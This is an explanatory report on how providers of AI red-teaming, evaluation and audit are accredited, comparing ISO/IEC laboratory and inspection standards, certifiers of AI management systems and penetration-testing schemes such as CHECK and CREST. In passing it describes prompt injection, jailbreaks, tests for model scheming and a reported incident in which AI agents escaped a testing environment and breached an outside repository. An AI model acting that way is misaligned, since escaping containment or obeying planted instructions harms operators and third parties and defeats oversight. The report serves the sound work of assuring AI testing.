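# Accreditation and competence standards for AI red-teaming and evaluation providers

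## What accreditation means and what AI testing firms do

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. Developers, their customers and governments pay or appoint outsiders, called evaluation providers, to do this and related work, such as measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon. These providers include accountancy firms, security companies, government institutes and small non-profits. Accreditation is one way to tell which of them are competent. An outside body examines a provider, states what the provider can do, and can later withdraw that statement.

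Anyone can sell AI red teaming. In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, said it was starting an accreditation scheme because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing company Vulcan, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that buyers may get a tester who downloads public benchmark questions or stock jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules) and runs them against the client's system. His complaint is plausible, though he has an interest in making it because he sells the more expensive alternative.

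The difficulty is worst when the tester finds nothing. A buyer can check a reported weakness by reproducing it, but a clean report may mean that the system is safe or that the tester did not know where to look. In a hypothetical case, a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious weakness. If a tester who would catch such a weakness 90% of the time finds none, the chance falls to about 9%. If the tester would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%, even though the two reports can look identical.

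Clients themselves cause some of the false comfort that red-teaming gives, and accrediting the tester would not prevent this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI developers from theft and sabotage, notes that organisations frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs afterwards.

### The accreditation chain

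Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets stated requirements, by test, inspection, audit or certification. Accreditation is a check on the bodies that do this work, or "checking the checkers", as the British Department for Business and Trade's guidance *Accreditation* puts it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines accreditation as a third party's formal demonstration that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks.

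UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, accredited the certifier BSI to audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI (BSI, 2025). BSI then audited and certified Accelleo, a British AI company that serves the defence sector (BSI, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). A customer of Accelleo who knows nothing about BSI can trace its certification back to UKAS. British law requires the government to monitor UKAS and requires UKAS to undergo regular peer evaluation, and ISO/IEC 17011 sets out what an accreditation body must do. Testing laboratories, like BSI, sit between the accreditation body and the client, but they are accredited under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and give their clients test reports instead of certificates.

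UKAS accredits BSI as competent to audit management systems, and BSI certifies the way Accelleo runs its AI work. Neither the accreditation nor the certification is evidence of how an Accelleo model behaves under attack.

Approval can apply to a person, a firm, a test method or a product, and approval of one does not extend to another. For example, the training and certification company PECB certifies people as lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, and PECB (2026) reported that this certification gained UKAS accreditation in August 2026. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* distinguishes such certification from a certificate for finishing a course, which records that someone completed the training and met its learning outcomes. Schemes also assess firms, because a firm can employ certified people and still send someone else to the job, or never review their work.

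A competent firm can also correctly run a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, hacking puzzles in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of text. A high score may reflect a real ability to carry out cyberattacks or only skill at puzzles. Method validation provides the evidence to tell which, and a firm's accreditation provides that evidence only if the assessors examined that method.

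The *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation states that accreditation is not an approval of any product, does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and does not cover changes the client makes after the test. The status lasts twelve months and applies only to the firm's scope, the list of services for which it has shown competence. When the scheme accredited its first five firms on 14 October 2026, the regulator's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that the status recognises particular abilities a firm has demonstrated and does not mean that it can perform every type of test, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*.

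### Formal and industry accreditation

People use the word "accreditation" loosely. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for Britain's communications regulator, found that it can mean approving products or their providers against a set of criteria, or approving those who do the assessing. Even statute is inconsistent. The UK's Online Safety Act uses "accredited technology" to mean software that detects illegal content accurately enough.

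The main distinction for AI testers is between formal and industry accreditation. UKAS's approval of BSI is formal because UKAS is a recognised national body and granted it under ISO/IEC 17011. Industry accreditation is approval by a trade or professional body under its own rules. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* describes an example, the status that CREST, a non-profit body for cybersecurity companies, opened in August 2026 for firms that test AI systems.

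The industry sense of accreditation is consistent with ISO/IEC's vocabulary, which allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from contracts or market acceptance as well as from government. British policy is stricter. The Department for Business and Trade recognises only UKAS for organisations operating in the UK, with exceptions for some international agreements, and warns that a firm that falsely suggests it holds accreditation in the legal sense may be committing an offence. The practical difference is that UKAS answers to peer evaluators and a government department, whereas an industry body answers mainly to its members and to the buyers who trust its name.

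PUBLIC judged that the rigid processes of third-party schemes like those UKAS runs give high assurance but make it harder for the schemes to adapt to fast-moving markets. That judgement is suggestive at best, because it rests on seven weeks of desk research across eleven schemes, but it is relevant to AI testing because that market moves very fast.

Buyers also have to check what an accreditation covers, since its title may not make this clear. Ten firms hold an AI-related CREST accreditation that dates from July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026), it recognises responsible use of AI within penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer system to report its weaknesses. The accreditation is therefore not evidence that any of the ten firms can test a chatbot.

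### Four kinds of work

Accreditation should attest to different things depending on the work, which varies a great deal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the term has been stretched to cover work ranging from manual attacks to automated runs that are hard to tell from ordinary benchmarking. Testing firms offer four rather different services.

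**Attacks on applications.** A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, is a language model connected to documents it can look up, tools it can operate and accounts it can read. Testers attack the whole system. They hide instructions in an uploaded file or a web page, or pose as an administrator, to see whether the assistant leaks data or does something it should not. The client receives a list of weaknesses in its application, with evidence for each. Vulcan, one of the five firms accredited in Singapore, does this work, as do security companies such as CrowdStrike, which says it has offered AI red-team services since 2024 (CrowdStrike, 2025). Leung's complaint about stock prompts applies most strongly here, because the worst weaknesses are often in the connections between the model and a particular client's tools and data, which a generic prompt list will not test.

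**Attempts to defeat a model's safeguards** target both the developer's model and the protections around it. Typical techniques, according to the Frontier Model Forum, include jailbreaks, long conversations that wear down a model's refusals, and requests that fall where two safety policies conflict. The developer learns which safeguards failed against which kinds of attack, then decides whether to strengthen them before release. Government institutes do some of this testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits pre-deployment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety issues that developers then fixed. The Forum concedes that results depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss a new kind of attack.

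**Measurement of dangerous capabilities.** Here the tester tries to find the most the model can do, for example in biology or in automating AI research, and compares the result with a threshold in the developer's safety policy. The tester delivers an estimate and the evidence for it. METR, a non-profit, builds suites of tasks that measure how far a model can carry out AI research on its own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A model that performs badly because the tester gave it poor prompts or tools will look safer than it is.

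**Audits of a developer's safety practices.** An auditor examines a company's models and also its security, its internal use of unreleased systems, and how its managers decide that a model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues define a full audit as one in which a third party with deep access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards. The auditor then reports its conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. They propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the peak of current practice, and level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible; at level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. BSI's audits against ISO/IEC 42001 are a narrower service that companies can already buy.

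### Four parts of competence

Most people take a good tester to be a technically skilled one. In AI testing, that skill includes knowledge that a security specialist may lack. For example, a tester probing a model's refusals on chemical weapons needs to know alternative notations for the same compound. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites evidence that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistics, law, history or ethics. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine AI knowledge with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

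Skilled attackers can still be bad at sound method and reporting. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines when such a rate is a valid measurement. If one firm counts a partial answer as a success and another requires complete working instructions, a rate of 40% from the first and 10% from the second cannot show which model is safer. No technical standard for frontier capability evaluations requires the two firms to use the same definition of success.

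Safe conduct means that the test itself harms nobody. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), security testers have long agreed with their hosts in advance on which actions are off limits and when findings become public, while AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms. This gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and breached the software repository Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes this incident alongside several others. Safe conduct also covers the tester's own security, because a developer may give the tester a version of a model with fewer protections than the public one.

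ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. Under its definitions, an outside consultant whom the client controls is still doing a first-party assessment, the same category as checking one's own work. A red team that tests only what the developer permits and publishes only what the developer approves arguably comes close to first-party assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and developer. In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, warned that demand for people who are both qualified and strictly independent could exceed supply.

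Existing schemes do not give these four parts equal weight. The criteria that the AI Verify Foundation published before its launch have headings for technical competence, track record, finances, operational readiness and business scope, but not for independence or safe conduct.

### Five views and three disputes

People disagree about how to accredit AI testing. Some would use the international system of national accreditation bodies, which already has rules for laboratories and certifiers. Others would extend the schemes that approve penetration-testing companies, arguing that much AI testing is security testing applied to AI systems. A third proposal is to certify individual testers before firms, because the testers hold the skill. Brundage and colleagues call for a dedicated programme for auditors of frontier AI, with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. Others want governments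 to register or authorise providers directly.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether skill at attacking AI systems is definite enough to write a competence standard for, setting out what testers must know and do and how they must show it. The second is whether the threat of suspension (temporary loss of accredited status) or withdrawal (cancellation of that status) changes how providers behave. The third is whether accreditation would have prevented the test failures of 2026.

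## Using the international system for laboratories and certifiers

The simplest way to accredit AI testers would be to use the system that already accredits testers in many other fields. The ISO/IEC 17000 family of standards includes 17025 for laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems and 17011 for accreditation bodies. These standards contain rules on conflicts of interest, staff competence, records, complaints and the claims allowed in reports. A European technical report on conformity assessment of AI draws on the same standards, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*.

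A new scheme would have to write most of those rules again. It would also start without recognition abroad, whereas national accreditation bodies have agreements to accept one another's work. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, an accreditation body's guide for laboratories, these agreements help test reports get accepted in other countries. If the argument is right, AI testing lacks only agreed test methods, criteria for judging the results, and assessors who understand both.

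Shea Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, makes the argument about missing content well, but for a different framework: ISAE 3000, the auditing profession's standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. He doubts that conformity assessment alone suits AI systems, because their outputs vary from run to run and with the setting. Brown founded BABL AI, which sells audits under ISAE 3000, so he benefits if buyers adopt the standard.

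Brown's best evidence, which is relevant to both frameworks, comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. Auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because criteria for that were largely absent and each firm had to write its own. Brown takes this as a success for the framework, but it also shows that a good framework can operate for some time without the criteria auditors need.

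Accreditation bodies argue for the ISO/IEC family of standards. UKAS founded the AI Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium with the TIC Council, a trade body for testing, inspection and certification companies. The consortium's chair, Adam Leon Smith, argues that international standards, with recognised ways of checking that companies meet them, would avoid a patchwork of incompatible national schemes. The IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies for certification, joined the consortium, as did NATA, Australia's national accreditation body.

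These organisations all sell or promote accredited services, so their agreement is weak evidence. Smith's list of unfinished work is more informative. It includes harmonised approaches to AI testing and a skills framework for AI assessors, which make up most of the missing content. Some of this content has started to appear. The Korean research institute ETRI led work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a published overview of AI system testing. The British government considers accreditation premature.

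### How a laboratory earns accreditation

A laboratory applies to an accreditation body and lists the tests for which it wants accreditation. The agreed list becomes its scope. Under the Irish accreditation body INAB's policy, *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024), a scope entry names the item tested, the property measured, the technique, and the laboratory procedure or published standard.

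The accreditation body then reviews the laboratory's documents. Compliance Gate's trade guide *ISO 17025 Accreditation for Product Testing Labs* advises laboratories to prepare their training records, staff qualifications, supplier list, internal audit report and sample test reports. Assessors visit next, and at least one should know the technical field. They interview staff, trace old reports back to the raw data and watch people carry out tests from the requested scope, which accreditors call witnessing.

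Three technical requirements matter most for AI. A laboratory must validate any method it invents or alters, but for a published standard method it need only verify that it can perform the method properly. It must also evaluate measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value plausibly lies given all the important sources of error. Where a method does not permit a rigorous calculation, ISO/IEC 17025 allows an estimate based on theory or experience. Finally, the laboratory must compare its performance with that of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist, usually through proficiency tests, in which several laboratories test the same item. For example, the food safety laboratory described in New Mexico State University's *Commitment to Quality* takes part in external proficiency tests for its microbiological work.

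After the visit, the assessors report any faults and the laboratory corrects them. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation. Assessors later return to examine a sample of the work (surveillance) and eventually reassess the laboratory in full. ISO/IEC 17011 allows at most five years between full assessments. To keep its UKAS accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must continue to meet the requirements.

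An accreditation body can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add or modify methods within agreed limits without reapplying each time. This addresses a common worry that AI attacks change too quickly for a fixed list of methods. The body first reviews the laboratory's competence and carries out a risk analysis, according to ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation*. A laboratory with such a scope could use a week-old jailbreak, provided it fell within a kind of testing that the assessors had already examined.

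### One laboratory, two requested scopes

Suppose a laboratory applies for accreditation in two tests of the same chat model. The first is a refusal-rate test, in which the laboratory sends the model a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests and reports the share that the model refuses. The second is an open search, in which staff spend two weeks looking for unknown ways to defeat the model's safeguards.

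| Requirement | Refusal-rate test | Open search |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Names the model, the property and a written procedure | Names the target and the kind of attack, but no quantity |
| Document review | Can pass | Can pass |
| Witnessed test | Assessors can repeat the test and compare the numbers | Assessors can judge the conduct of the work, but not what the testers missed |
| Method validation | Check the scoring against human readers | Plant known weaknesses and count how many the testers find |
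| Measurement uncertainty | Calculable | Calculable for an attack that works, but not for a search that finds nothing |
| Proficiency test | Several laboratories test one frozen model | Possible, but nobody has a complete list of right answers |

The refusal-rate test fits ISO/IEC 17025 well. Suppose the model refuses 920 of the 1,000 requests, or 92%. If the requests are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error for the pool's refusal rate is about 1.7 percentage points either way. Brown lists the number of model outputs needed for a sufficient sample among the questions that assurance has yet to settle. For this test, the laboratory can use ordinary statistics to work out the number from the margin it wants, and halving the margin takes four times as many requests.

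Scoring can introduce a larger error than sampling. Most laboratories would probably use another AI model to classify each answer as a refusal or a failure. If that grader labels every refusal correctly but labels one in five harmful answers as a refusal, the 80 failures it recorded correspond to about 100 real ones. The true refusal rate is then 90%, which is outside the margin. Method validation should catch this, because the laboratory has to compare the grader with human readers before relying on it.

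UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* introduces two bulletins on how accredited bodies, such as laboratories, use AI as a tool. One of them was written with the German accreditation body DAkkS. The bulletins don't cover the testing of AI systems, and they add no new requirements. But UKAS expects an accredited body that adopts AI to notify UKAS, describe the system, and state where it uses the system and how heavily it relies on it.

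The buyer learns little from the refusal-rate test, because a model can refuse all 1,000 requests and still comply when someone rephrases one of them. This scope would let the kind of tester Leung complained about run stock prompts and put an accreditation mark on the report.

Buyers of red teaming usually want an open-ended search for attacks, and parts of that search also fit ISO/IEC 17025. Once a tester finds a working attack, the laboratory can run it 200 times and report a success rate with a margin of error. Assessors can check whether the laboratory keeps good records, handles the client's model securely and reproduces its findings. The standard also lets authorised staff report opinions and interpretations alongside results, so the report can include a statement such as "these safeguards are weak for a product of this kind" if the laboratory labels it as an opinion.

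Accreditation can't easily establish how likely the team was to find a weakness that was there. The obvious way to estimate this is to plant known weaknesses. If the team finds seven out of ten, its estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. That rules out the tester in the earlier example who catches a weakness 20% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish a mediocre team from an excellent one. Someone also has to think of a weakness before planting it, so this test can't cover the attacks that worry developers most, which nobody has thought of yet.

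So a laboratory could plausibly get accredited for both scopes, but the accreditation would be strong evidence of competence only for the less useful test. For the open search, it would mainly show that the team works carefully and reports honestly. That is worth having because AI testers often fail to define what counts as a success, but most buyers would take "accredited AI testing laboratory" to mean more than that.

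### Accrediting judgement through inspection

If the open search depends on expert judgement, ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection, may suit it better. ISO/IEC defines inspection as examining something and determining whether it meets specific requirements or, on the basis of professional judgement, general ones. A lift inspector, for example, does not need a validated measurement for every part of a lift. An AI inspector might attack a system for two weeks and then judge whether its safeguards meet a general requirement, such as resistance to a skilled attacker with no inside access.

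Under ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection body must still document any non-standard method and show that it is appropriate. It must also monitor its inspectors, normally by having someone competent observe them at work. This relies more on the inspector's competence and less on the method, which seems right for red teaming. But people trust lift inspectors' judgement partly because lifts fail in well-understood ways and inspectors eventually learn when they were wrong. AI red teamers get much less of that feedback. An accreditor would also need assessors who can tell sound judgement from confident guessing, and few such people exist.

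AI has one precedent, though it does not cover chat models. In June 2026 the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB, 2026) accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to ISO/IEC 17020. The lab inspects physical AI systems, such as robots, against safety requirements. ANAB described this as its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, which it contrasted with generative AI, which operates mainly in digital environments.

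The case also shows that accreditation doesn't guarantee the degree of independence a buyer may expect. The lab serves companies that build with Halos, NVIDIA's own product, so NVIDIA has an interest in seeing its customers' systems pass. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 distinguishes inspection bodies that are independent of all parties from those that belong to a designer or supplier, and it requires safeguards from the latter. A buyer of AI inspection should therefore ask which type a provider is.

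### Precedents from security laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 can cover adversarial work, and accreditation bodies already accredit companies that do it. In June 2026 SolaSec, a small Texas security company, received ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026), which is valid for two years. Its scope includes penetration tests of web applications, cloud systems and wireless networks, as well as phishing exercises and a "red team readiness exercise". The scope lists SolaSec's own types of test for these services instead of published standards, and ANAB granted them under its flexible-scope rules. This work is the nearest existing equivalent of the open search.

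Palindrome Technologies, a New Jersey laboratory, takes the more traditional approach of testing against published documents. The scope attached to ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) for Palindrome lists version 4.2 of the OWASP Testing Guide, a public manual for web security testers, for web applications, and specifications from the telecoms standards body 3GPP for mobile network equipment. Customers can look up what Palindrome undertakes to check, whereas SolaSec's customers have to rely more on ANAB's assessors having examined the company's own methods carefully. Few such documents exist for AI testing, and standards for AI red teaming are still in draft, so early applicants would probably resemble SolaSec.

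Neither scope lists a test of an AI model. As of October 2026, no published ISO/IEC 17025 scope appears to name AI red teaming, although accreditation bodies list their laboratories in many separate national directories and one may have gone unnoticed. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Certyfikat akredytacji laboratorium badawczego Nr AB 261* (2025) covers the laboratories of the Łukasiewicz Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in Katowice, but it leaves the list of accredited activities to a separate scope document. The institute's name is not evidence that those activities include AI red teaming.

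Laboratories that evaluate security products offer a fuller model. They work to ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, which governments and companies use to judge products such as smart cards and firewalls. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, 2021) goes through ISO/IEC 17025 clause by clause and adds requirements for these laboratories. Evaluators may not assess products they helped to develop or advised on. A supervisor must observe each evaluator at work every year, and the laboratory must review the evaluator's competence in each test method. According to a note in the specification, a laboratory may lose its standing with a scheme if key technical staff leave, which would be a serious risk for an AI red team of six people.

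Much of this could go into an AI version almost unchanged, but some of it would need more thought. For example, the specification requires laboratories to isolate their test networks so that nothing outside influences the results. An AI laboratory would also need to contain the system under test, which may try to get out.

The Common Criteria also offer a way to limit an open-ended search. Their evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. A laboratory can then report that a product resisted attackers up to a stated level, which is more useful than reporting that it found nothing. A laboratory testing AI could similarly rate attacks by staff hours, number of queries and access to the model's internals, though its claim would still depend on how skilled its attackers were.

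The product-security field has a competence standard for individual evaluators, ISO/IEC 19896. Part 3, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO, 2025), sets out the knowledge and skills that Common Criteria evaluators need. The previous edition's title also included "effectiveness", roughly the ability to apply knowledge and skill productively. According to a draft revision of part 1, the drafters had listed knowledge, skills, experience, education and effectiveness as elements of competence, but kept only the first two after comments from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. Effectiveness is arguably the element that buyers of red teaming care about most. Still, the series shows that experts can agree on a written competence standard for people who test security, at least where they share a detailed evaluation method.

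### Accredited certifiers of AI management systems

The accreditation of certifiers has moved further into AI than any other part of the international system. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard against which BSI certified Accelleo, dates from December 2023. Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for them.

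UKAS piloted its approach with seven certifiers, and its assessors watched them carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Twelve more organisations had applications under way by September 2025. In November 2025 BSI announced that it was the first certifier to hold UKAS accreditation for this work, in addition to accreditation from RvA, the Dutch national body. The American compliance company A-LIGN (2024) had already announced its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2024.

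UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 almost two years after the standard was published, even though certifiers already understood this type of audit from information security. A-LIGN gained accreditation in about ten months, before the specialised standard, ISO/IEC 42006, existed. Accreditation can therefore happen faster when an accreditor is willing to act before the specialised standard is ready. Accrediting AI attack skills would be harder because accreditors would have no familiar audit to adapt.

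None of this covers skill at attack, as the competence rules in ISO's *Information technology* (2025), the text of ISO/IEC 42006, show. An auditor needs four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, including or alongside at least one year related to AI. The auditor also needs at least 24 hours of relevant training, and experience from ten audit days or three management-system audits. The team must know about AI risk, data quality, bias, the law and the client's business. Nobody has to have broken a model's safeguards or be able to recognise a good attempt. During a transition period, an audit team leader may count three information-security audits in place of three AI ones.

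The omission is reasonable because these auditors examine a developer's management system. They might ask whether the developer has its models red-teamed, who reads the results, and whether anybody fixes the faults. A developer with a weak red team could still answer all three questions well if its paperwork were excellent. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a client withhold source code and raw data if the certifier concludes that it can audit the management system adequately without them. The standard also requires each certificate to carry a statement that the certificate does not authorise product labelling.

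Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, warns in its article *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes assume ISO/IEC 42006 covers all AI audit and assurance, when it covers one very specific audit. BSI sells management system certification and model testing separately. A client who wants evidence of how a language model behaves has to buy BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, in which BSI tests the model's outputs against defined criteria.

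## Extending penetration-testing schemes to AI systems

Penetration testers attack systems for a living, which auditors of AI management systems never have to do. The bodies that approve penetration-testing firms have spent two decades deciding which ones to trust. Supporters of extending these schemes want the same bodies to assess AI testing as well.

Buyers of penetration tests and buyers of AI red-teaming have much the same difficulty judging what they are paying for. "Penetration test" is not a protected term, as Claranet's *CREST Penetration Testing* (2026) points out, so a client may get either manual testing by experts or an automated scan, and the reports can look alike. Leung makes a similar complaint about AI testers who run stock prompts. The work also overlaps, because an AI assistant usually sits inside a web application with user accounts, databases and connections to other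 software, all of which penetration testers already know how to attack. Penetration-testing schemes also have detailed rules on conduct, which AI red teams often lack.

These schemes have not clearly solved the problem. Claranet, which sells CREST-accredited tests, was still describing it twenty years after CREST began. CREST has over 500 accredited member companies, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026), so firms evidently value the status. But buyers can't tell from this whether accredited firms find more weaknesses than other firms.

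### How CHECK admits firms

CHECK is the scheme through which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, approves companies to test government and other sensitive systems. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets requirements for the company, its testing method and its reports.

The company must hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed security certification, for the systems on which it keeps customers' information. It must also name people who are accountable for three roles:

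- The **service owner** answers for the CHECK service as a whole and sends the NCSC an annual report.
- The **technical lead** answers for the quality of tests and reports and for the training of staff. The NCSC normally expects an experienced penetration tester but doesn't insist on one.
- The **primary team leader** answers for a particular test, including the team's behaviour, its method and the final report.

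Everyone on a test team must be registered with the NCSC and hold at least SC clearance, a level of government security vetting. Team leaders and members also need professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, a requirement that replaced the approved exams in November 2024.

Before a test, the testing company and the customer agree on the system, the threats to consider and a realistic amount of time. If the customer asks for a test that the company knows will not help, the company must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the report must record both the advice and the customer's decision. The report must also list any restrictions the customer imposed. *AI Security Priorities* complained of red teams with too few resources and too many restrictions, and these rules would at least let readers see when a test that found no problems had been limited.

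The standard also allows companies to use automated scanners, but not to rely heavily on them without enough interpretation of the results.

CHECK's most useful feature for AI testing is probably the NCSC's access to finished reports. Each company's contracts must allow it to give the NCSC a copy of the report, and its technical lead must act on the NCSC's feedback. The NCSC can therefore judge a firm by what it delivered to a customer as well as by what it promised when it applied. Reading reports should expose vague findings and badly scoped tests, but it will not reveal weaknesses that the team missed.

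CHECK sets minimum tests for infrastructure and web applications but none for AI systems. It mentions language models only in two footnotes, which credit a model with definitions of terms such as "port scanning". An AI annex could still borrow a good deal from CHECK. Testers must attack a web application under different user roles, because the system may behave differently for each. They must also test the trust relationships between parts of a network that have different security procedures. Equivalent tests for an AI assistant would check whether an ordinary customer can obtain an administrator's data, and whether the assistant can be made to follow instructions on an untrusted web page.

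Other rules would also need rewriting, such as CHECK's requirement that testers confirm, whenever possible, that a vulnerability is present. Many flaws in ordinary software work every time, but an attack on a language model may work only occasionally. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 2% chance of success. A tester who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once, and needs 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. An AI annex would have to specify how many attempts are enough, which the present annexes do not do.

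CHECK also requires testers to recommend a solution for each vulnerability, with alternatives if the full solution can't be put in place within a reasonable time. Many jailbreaks have no full solution, so the alternatives would make up most of the advice. A tester might recommend removing the assistant's access to customer accounts because nobody can guarantee that it will ignore malicious instructions.

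### How CREST admits firms

CREST relies more heavily on documents. An applicant completes a general application, covering areas such as staff vetting, contractors, information security and complaints, and then a separate application for each type of service. For penetration testing, CREST reviews how the firm prepares, scopes and carries out a test, what it does afterwards, and how it stores and destroys data.

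The firm supports its application with evidence such as sample contracts, proof of insurance and its conflict-of-interest policy. According to CREST's *Accreditation overview*, the accreditation team responds within six weeks, and a firm that falls short has 90 days to resubmit at no extra charge. CREST may audit the firm on site. Membership lasts a year, and the firm pays an application fee and an annual fee.

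For vulnerability assessment, which largely means scanning systems for known weaknesses, CREST adds a technical assessment of the firm's capability and use of tools. For security operations centres, which monitor networks for attacks, it adds a virtual audit to check that the firm uses the procedures it submitted. CREST lists no extra step for penetration testing, although that is arguably where buyers would learn the most from a practical test.

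CREST also does not require a firm's testers to have passed its own exams. *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that CREST assesses individuals on their skills and experience or on any qualifications they hold, and that it wants the team as a whole to have enough competent people.

A member company must also agree to CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2022), which binds the company and its consultants to uphold the code's intention as well as its letter. Companies are also expected to behave as they described in their applications. This matters in a scheme that relies on documents, because a firm that describes careful reviews and then skips them has broken the code as well as its own policy.

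CREST has a practical advantage over CHECK for AI work because its members operate in dozens of countries, while CHECK's clearance requirement ties it to Britain. A developer in California could hire a CREST member much more easily than assemble a team with British security clearance.

### CREST's three AI products

CREST launched three AI products in the summer of 2026, and only one of them concerns the testing of AI systems.

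| Product | Opened | What CREST assesses | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Use | 28 July | How a security firm governs its own use of AI | New domain in the general company requirements |
| AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | 28 July | How a firm uses AI while carrying out penetration tests | Optional annex to the penetration-testing standard |
| Security Testing of AI | 25 August | Whether a firm can test clients' AI systems | Further accreditation for firms that hold or seek the penetration-testing one |

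The July products respond to a change in how security firms work. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on CREST's survey of 26 firms that do threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate particular real attackers. Of these firms, 81% used AI beyond the experimental stage. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests by itself, though one commercial provider did. Asked which uses most clearly need a client's explicit approval, 92% chose sending client information to an outside AI service and 62% chose autonomous testing actions.

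The sample is small, and the firms were describing their own practice. Even so, a client has good reason to want an outside check on a tester whose software can act on the client's network. But if the controls require a person to approve each step, the simulated attack slows down, and the client may overestimate how quickly its defenders respond. CREST's survey report recommends that testers document such changes to the test conditions.

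No firm held CREST's AI-Enabled Penetration Testing accreditation when it opened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. Five weeks later, ten firms from seven countries held it, including JUMPSEC, Packetlabs and ImmuniWeb, as Compare the Cloud reported in *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. More than 50 members had started the process by the launch date, so the speed may reflect early preparation. It also suggests that CREST was mainly reviewing policies and records, which takes less time than watching firms at work.

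CREST's standard, Security Testing of AI, covers what a buyer of AI red teaming wants to know about a provider. According to Tarre (2026), *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, the areas assessed include the competence of the firm's practitioners, its testing methods, tools, governance and quality controls, and its process for finding risks specific to AI. The firm must also produce the evidence behind its conclusions.

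CREST does not post its standards openly but emails them to people who complete a form. The public descriptions of the August standard give its headings without its thresholds. They do not state a minimum level of experience for testers, a number of attempts per attack or any required tools. A buyer who wants to know how demanding the accreditation is should therefore get the full standard and ask bidders what they submitted under each heading.

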